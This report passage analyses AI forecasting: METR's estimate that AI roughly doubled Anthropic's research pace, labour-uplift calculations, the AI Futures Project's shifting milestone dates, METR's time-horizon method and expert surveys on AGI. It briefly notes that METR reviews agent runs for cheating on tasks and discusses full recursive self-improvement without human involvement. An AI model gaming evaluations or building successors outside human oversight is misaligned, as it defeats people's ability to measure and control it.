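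Anthropic's earlier public statements suggest that it was not exaggerating the speed-up either. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

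The number two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The policy applies the term "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when two conditions hold. Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating the work, rather than from extra compute or other inputs. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

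### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated how much faster they would need to work. Her estimate assumes that AI causes the whole doubling.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, first measures capability by effective compute, as Todd does. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. Let *R* be the factor by which AI has sped up progress as a whole, and *s* the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. Algorithms must now improve *a* times as fast, where

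a = 1 + (R − 1) / s

If progress doubles and algorithms used to supply half of it, *a* is 3, while if they used to supply two thirds, *a* is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 but uses a range of 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the speed-up is and how much of it AI caused.

Her next assumption concerns how researchers discover better algorithms. They need computing power to test ideas as well as time to think of them. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and gives them equal weight:

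pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, making algorithms improve *a* times as fast takes *a*² times as much labour. Her range of 2 to 3 for *a* therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, she assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the labour uplift has to be about 10. If *a* starts at 2.5, its square is 6.25, and an uplift of 10 would mean that the same progress now takes about 26% more research effort, counting labour and compute together.

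Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days while the outside world lives through one. They would think, read, type and hold meetings ten times faster, but an experiment that takes a week would still take a week. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually provide a smaller uplift, since a team of ten has to coordinate and rarely does ten times the work of one good person.

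The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. It leaves out the step about harder ideas and assumes that algorithms previously accounted for half of all progress. The second and third rows assume that AI caused 80% of the extra speed in METR's 1.9 and 1.4 estimates. The weights in the last two rows are invented for illustration.

| Pace of progress due to AI | Weight of labour in research | How much faster algorithms improve | Labour uplift required |
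|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0× | 1/2 | 3.0× | 9× |
| 1.72× | 1/2 | 2.4× | 6× |
| 1.32× | 1/2 | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 2.0× | 2/3 | 3.0× | 5.2× |
| 2.0× | 1/3 | 3.0× | 27× |

Cotra says the uplift could be substantially more or less than 10, and the table supports this. The estimate that includes all developers requires less than a threefold uplift, but the required uplift rises steeply if compute for experiments matters more than she assumes. If compute matters enough to require an uplift of 27, AI has probably not doubled the pace of progress, because an uplift that large would be hard to believe when people still supervise nearly all the work.

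### Doubts about the measurement

Cotra notes that her figure fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12. This is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's trial of early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but it is still hard for people to judge their own speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and considered the results little evidence of risk either way, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

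Staff can also correctly estimate how much AI speeds up their own tasks but overestimate how much it speeds up the company. Suppose a project used to take five weeks of programming and five weeks of waiting for experiments. Making the programming ten times faster cuts the total from ten weeks to five and a half, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Anthropic can speed this up further by moving people and chips to whatever is slowest, but that also takes time.

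The 1.9 estimate comes from the models' scores, not from anyone's impressions. If Anthropic's researchers exaggerate, Cotra's tenfold figure loses some support, but the evidence for the doubling is unaffected.

The objection that benchmarks are not research is harder to answer. Benchmarks come with a clear question and a way to mark the answer, so they don't test whether AI can decide what to ask or whether to believe a result, as a research team must. METR itself says the link between the index and broader ability is uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

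Anthropic offers some evidence closer to research, from an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Expected results ranged from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer well to full-scale models. So the agents were excellent at reaching a measurable goal, which is also what benchmarks test.

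A second experiment tested judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It preferred the choice of Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025, and that of Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. The researcher had chosen badly in every case, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The rise of 13 percentage points in five months is more informative, though it is imprecise with only 129 cases.

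Anthropic replies that good judgement may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, researchers who delegate everything else to it can pursue many more of their own ideas. This argument is plausible for next year's models but less convincing for abilities such as continual learning, where researchers may need a new idea rather than many small fixes.

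The assessment also covers only one company. Amodei believes the whole industry is accelerating. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that others may have sped up less, but outsiders can't see most of those companies' unreleased models, and such models raised the estimate for Anthropic. METR would need similar access to OpenAI and Google to find out whether they have sped up as much, though a speedup at one company would be enough to bring AGI sooner.

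### A shorter gap between dramatic progress and AGI

Pichai expected a period in which AI would be changing the world dramatically but not yet be general. Its length depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that AI has just become capable enough for dramatic change, and that AGI is three years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025. At twice that pace, AGI would be 18 months away, and if the pace then kept doubling every year, it would be only about a year away.

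Forecasts that the pace will keep rising are far more speculative than the evidence that it has risen. Cotra calculates that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding gains would produce superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Nearly all of the rise in those figures took place within six months. The assessment also persuaded some forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, to move their dates.

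Faster research could also offset the chip shortage that Todd expects around 2030, if it made algorithms improve about eightfold a year. With his growth rates and Cotra's first step, METR's 1.9 estimate implies that AI would make algorithms improve about 18-fold a year, which is more than enough. The 1.4 estimate implies about 6.6-fold, which is slightly too little. Both figures are optimistic for the 2030s, because a chip shortage would also leave researchers with less compute for experiments.

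Jaggedness is less of an obstacle to AGI if AI is good at AI research. A system that cannot learn continually might still help researchers build one that can. AI would stay just short of AGI for many years only if faster research did little to fix its remaining weaknesses, such as weaknesses in abilities nobody knows how to test.

AI's effects on the world would speed up less, since clinical trials and company reorganisations would still take time. Amodei allows for this delay. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, but in September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. If research keeps accelerating, AGI might therefore come before many of the changes Pichai had in mind. A forecaster who believes this should raise P(A), the chance of AGI by 2030, but should not assume that P(D), the chance of dramatic impact by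 then, rises by as much.

Companies and governments could also deliberately lengthen the time between dramatic progress and AGI. Amodei now wants them to slow AI progress so that safety work can keep up, and expects that progress "will still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people. Such limits could allow several years of dramatic progress before AGI, even if Anthropic's researchers already know how to go faster.

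## The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier by a year or more in November 2026 because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo founded this small forecasting group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Unlike the AI companies, it publishes a mathematical model, each author's estimates for the model's inputs, and new dates every few months. Outsiders can therefore see how far a date moved and why.

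### Three milestones

The group forecasts three main milestones and defines two of them by a choice that an AI company would make.

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
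- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

An Automated Coder only has to be worth more to the company than its engineers, so it could still be worse than them at parts of the job. A SAR could be very bad at sales or medicine. Both could therefore arrive, and have large effects, without AGI. The group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. This is a stricter standard than Pichai's, since he was answering a question about expert-level work in many of the main fields.

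The dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. A delay caused by a law or an agreed pause would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong, but the possibility of such a delay makes the unconditional chance of TED-AI by 2030 lower than the forecasts imply.

### How METR measures a time horizon

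The group originally dated the Automated Coder with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

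P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures make *β* about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of only about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require hundreds of very short, varied tasks with almost no faulty ones.

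The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time a person would need, and the AI is usually several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR bases the human times on testers who had never seen the project before, so someone who already knew it would finish sooner.

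Horizons doubled about every 210 days over the long run, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, according to Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later, though Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

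The scale is less reliable for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the others. By May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November contains much longer tasks, which should help.

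It also contains tasks that call for judgement, and AI did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to be good at designing tests.

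### From a horizon to a date

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target horizon. If a model has an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours and an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of about 2,000 hours, or one working year, the horizon has to grow 1,333-fold, which is about 10.4 doublings. That would take about 42 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 57 months if it doubles every five and a half.

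AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. From the same starting point, the old values give 12 doublings over 66 months. The shorter doubling time removes 18 of those months, and the lower horizon removes another six. The required horizon is the more arbitrary of the two numbers, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and Lifland and his co-authors doubt that any finite one does.

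Forty-two months from April 2026 is autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, partly because he expects doublings to get quicker. If each took 10% less time than the one before (an invented figure), 10.4 doublings would take about 27 months instead of 42, ending in mid-2028. On that assumption, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months, meaning that AI could match people at projects of any length. A small assumption about the shape of the curve can therefore determine the date, and METR found that a plain exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

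Another reason is that the group counts AI's own contribution to research, which a straight extrapolation leaves out.

### How the model works

The AI Futures Model follows AI progress forward in time, one simulated future after another:

1. Each run starts with the growth of computing power and of human research staff, and turns them into effective compute. The authors expect growth in both to slow.
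2. The model fixes how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, using time horizons, coding uplift or AI companies' revenue as a guide.
3. As effective compute rises, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve, so the last few tasks take longer to automate.
4. More coding work gets done, so better algorithms arrive sooner and raise effective compute further. Since August 2026 the model has also required a company to train a new system before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes very sudden jumps less likely.
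5. AI also improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments. Lifland estimates that the best researchers' taste is about four times as valuable as a typical researcher's. Once AI has both the coding skill and the taste, it can replace the researchers.

The authors repeat this with inputs drawn from their own ranges and get a spread of dates for each milestone. They then adjust the results by judgement. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster, moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data that may be hard to obtain. Brendan Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

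Of the three guides in the second step, the most heavily weighted is coding uplift, the labour uplift of software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift were only 1.2 in August 2026, the date would be a year later. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction for one unusually strong model, the date would be November 2027.

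Kokotajlo was struck that all three guides produced nearly the same date. But he guessed the inputs for all of them, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

### From AI 2027 to November 2026

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. In it, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 and AI passes the human level that year. AI reaches superintelligence by early 2028 and runs most of the economy by about 2029. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and his colleagues' medians were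 later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

Later in 2025, AI fell behind the scenario. A reply to tdo's post pointed out that one of the scenario's curves showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo had already moved their dates later in December 2025, when they published a new model. The table gives their medians for the Automated Coder from that model onwards.

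| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision came mainly from faster growth in time horizons. The forecasters also noticed that coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that automated research was close.

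By August the authors estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

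AI 2027's predictions about society were less accurate than its predictions about technology. Its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The chapter for mid-2026 also had China's government merging the country's AI projects, but no sign of that had appeared.

The group changed its dates again on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates are the earliest, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

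Lifland's change of mind is more striking. In August he gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. Three months later he thought a more demanding milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

### Six methods in November

The group took from METR's assessment the estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. It then dated the SAR in several ways:

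| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
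| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is again weaker than it looks, because most of these methods depend on data from one company. Two use staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity, which the group concedes may be too high. Davidson's model assumes that AI research can keep accelerating without more computing power, which is disputed. Several of the extrapolations, however, lean towards later dates, because they leave out any further speed-up as AI takes over more of the research.

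The February 2027 date warrants the most caution. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November. For the new forecast, the group discarded the runs that were too slow to meet that threshold and took the date from the few that remained. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. When the group also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later because AI's contribution was growing less steeply in the runs that met both conditions.

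Discarding runs is sensible if the model is sound and only its inputs were off. But a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thought in August that there was a 10% chance of a serious flaw in the model, and that a speed-up like this was 30% likely if the model was flawed. After seeing the speed-up, she should put the chance of a flaw at about 45%. Lifland and his colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusions. The speed-up they matched was also only an estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, and a figure near that would have looked quite ordinary in August.

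The evidence on research taste is mixed. Halstead cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research problems with checkable answers. But METR's staff found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed. A company that relied on AI alone would need it both to solve such problems and to design useful evaluations, so METR's experience makes February look too early.

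### Objections and replies

Some critics reject the time horizon as a measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its staff's peers. METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it found that agents do worse on messier ones. Lifland and his co-authors wrote in August that the measure had "huge weaknesses" for forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive, so they turned to uplift and revenue.

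In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months, the time that about five doublings take at the latest pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may hand AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the growth.

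Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He now argues that they are evidence about the automation of AI research, not about what comes after it. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as the next step in the same process. METR's findings give no evidence about whether a lack of data from medicine, law or management will hold AI back. Lifland had partly granted this in August, when he said that the model lets data improve in step with algorithms and that a better treatment would probably make his dates a bit later.

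Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speedup. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more. In a model by Greenblatt, twice the usual experiment compute would speed up progress 1.24-fold without any help from AI. If researchers did get that much, AI would account for a factor of about 1.6 in the doubling that METR estimated, and the group would have to keep a slightly slower set of runs.

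He also doubts the uplift that staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would trade 40% of the team's headcount for the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only 1.3. But the question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the full uplift must be larger. Kokotajlo's August figure of 2 was already half of what Anthropic's staff had reported.

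In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI will automate research sooner than he had thought, but he is less sure that this will lead rapidly to superintelligence. He reasons that progress has roughly doubled in speed without being held back by a shortage of compute for experiments. That rules out the strictest views about such a shortage, though it could still slow progress later. This is a good reason to trust the group's dates for a SAR more than its dates for TED-AI.

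### What the revisions say about reliability

Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something, but they should not be able to predict the direction of their next change, because if they could, they should have made it already. In 2025 the group moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so its revisions pass this test over the whole period. The three revisions in 2026 were all in the same direction, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

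Other forecasters revised their dates along with the AI Futures Project. In 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT appeared, most people who had published dates for AGI moved them earlier. During 2025 Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the community on the prediction site Metaculus all moved their dates later, while Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026 the forecasters who revised their dates all seem to have moved them earlier. Because their definitions of AGI differ, the directions of these changes are more reliable than the dates. People who follow the same news and data tend to change their minds together, so many of them revising at once is little more evidence than one of them doing so.

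The changes forecasters made to their dates in 2025 are hard to defend in hindsight, because progress was speeding up even as it fell short of their hopes. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was quite possible, and GPT-5 fell far short of it. Yet by his own figures, horizons were doubling about 50% faster than their long-run rate. Todd's scoring suggests that almost everyone he checked had expected AI to progress too slowly. A sceptical essay, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, now carries a note that begins "It looks like I was wrong!" In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November it was about 40 hours.

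The latest revision may be an overcorrection by people who have been too slow three times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of them were only catching up with what the companies had been telling them for months. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. His forecast seems a safer reading of the evidence than February 2027.

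Over a year, Kokotajlo's median forecasts have moved by about two years and Lifland's by more. Shifts that large make the difference between 2027 and 2029 hard to take seriously. They matter less for Kokotajlo's view of 2030, because his median for TED-AI was 2030 even when he was at his most cautious. Lifland, however, thought in December 2025 that even an Automated Coder would probably not exist by 2030, and he now expects AI to have replaced the best human AI researchers by 2028.

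## Surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and economists

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who follow AI closely. Larger and more varied groups put AGI much later, around the middle of the century, but expect AI to matter a great deal well before then. Surveys of these groups are highly relevant to Pichai's claim because the organisers often ask separately what AI will be able to do and what it will change.

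### A monthly panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is the most detailed of these surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts, launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. It began with 339 experts: 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the early 2010s.

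Panellists answer a new set of questions about once a month and explain their answers in writing. The institute usually reports the median answer in each group, after weighting the public's answers to match the US population. It can also ask the same people a question again to see whether they have changed their minds.

In the first three waves, during 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The public expected 10%. Experts thought AI would use 7% of US electricity in 2030, and that driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. They expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the past trend continued. Amodei warned of a much larger effect, that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear.

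The electricity forecast may prove too low. The United States uses a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, and 7% of that is a continuous draw of somewhat more than 30 gigawatts. AI was already drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026.

Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying. They attribute only about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Profession explains very little. When they compared pairs of expert groups question by question, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Economists on the panel were not clearly more sceptical than people who work in the AI industry.

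### The dispute over three scenarios

One question from the first wave drew more criticism than the rest. The institute described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
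- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents, and compresses years of research into months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

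Critics objected that the survey offered no scenario slower than "slow". A panellist who expected AI to stall in 2026 still had to choose a scenario that included kitchen robots, and the label "slow" may have encouraged people to treat that scenario as the minimum. The institute had told panellists to pick the best overall match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and one of its researchers replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. The difficulty remains, because AI had gone well past the slow scenario in programming by late 2026. A panellist who doubts the robots will arrive therefore has to decide how to weigh household chores against software engineering.

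The more serious objection was that the percentages were not probabilities, because the institute had asked what share of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A panellist who was certain that 23% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even though she saw no chance of it becoming the majority view. Another who thought the rapid scenario had a 60% chance of coming true, and that nearly everyone would then recognise it, might answer 60% or 95%, depending on how she read the question. The institute chose this form so that it could score the answers against a future vote and reward accuracy. In late 2025 it accepted the criticism and rewrote its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid", not as the probability of rapid progress by 2030.

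### AGI around 2050

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

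This is the "expert" level on the *Levels of AGI* scale, and the word "every" makes it very demanding. A system that beat nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but only eight in ten air traffic controllers would not count. More than half of the LEAP panellists must also agree that such a system exists, which may take a while.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

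Press reports and summaries tend to leave out the condition. Multiplying the conditional probability by 0.8 gives only a rough estimate of the overall probability, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

| Date | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The institute did not publish a figure for 2030, but if the 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2039, about 5% falls before 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance of a comparably demanding milestone before 2028. They had seen METR's assessment of Anthropic, which came out six months after this survey wave closed, but one report is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

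### Large effects without AGI

In the same wave, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is something like the rise of humans.

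Experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 24% and level 10 11%. They thus see a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, although they give AGI only a little over a 20% chance by then. The formula from the beginning of this report shows how much of that impact has to come without AGI. P(D|A) can't exceed 1, so

P(D|not A) ≥ (P(D) − P(A)) / (1 − P(A))

With P(D) at 0.70 and P(A) at 0.22, experts would have to see at least a 62% chance of an effect on the scale of electricity in a world without AGI, even if AGI were certain to have such an effect. For levels 9 and 10 together, which are closer to Karnofsky's transformative AI, P(D) is 0.35 and the minimum falls to 17%. These figures are rough because they combine averages with medians, but the difference between them is large. The panel agrees with Pichai if "dramatic" means something like electricity,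 but much of the probability of a change on the scale of agriculture may depend on AGI.

The answers are consistent because the two questions involve very different standards. A technology can change a century, as electricity did, without being good at everything, but the panel's definition of AGI requires excellence in every office job. The panel was forecasting 2040, however, so its answers support Pichai's order of events more than his date.

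Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI's impact had risen slightly since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Many participants changed their forecasts by more than one level, with 15% raising them and 11% lowering them.

### Eight-hour tasks

The panel's forecasts of AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete at a given success rate) are harder to defend. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the record time horizon was an hour and a half.

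The experts also forecast that the 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run trend. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only another 1.2 doublings, so if that takes until the start of 2030, each doubling takes about 29 months. As a group, the experts expected the trend to hold until the end of 2026 and doublings to take four times as long after that. METR's data showed no sign of such a slowdown. Some experts may have doubted that METR would be able to measure such long tasks, which would be a better reason for a late date.

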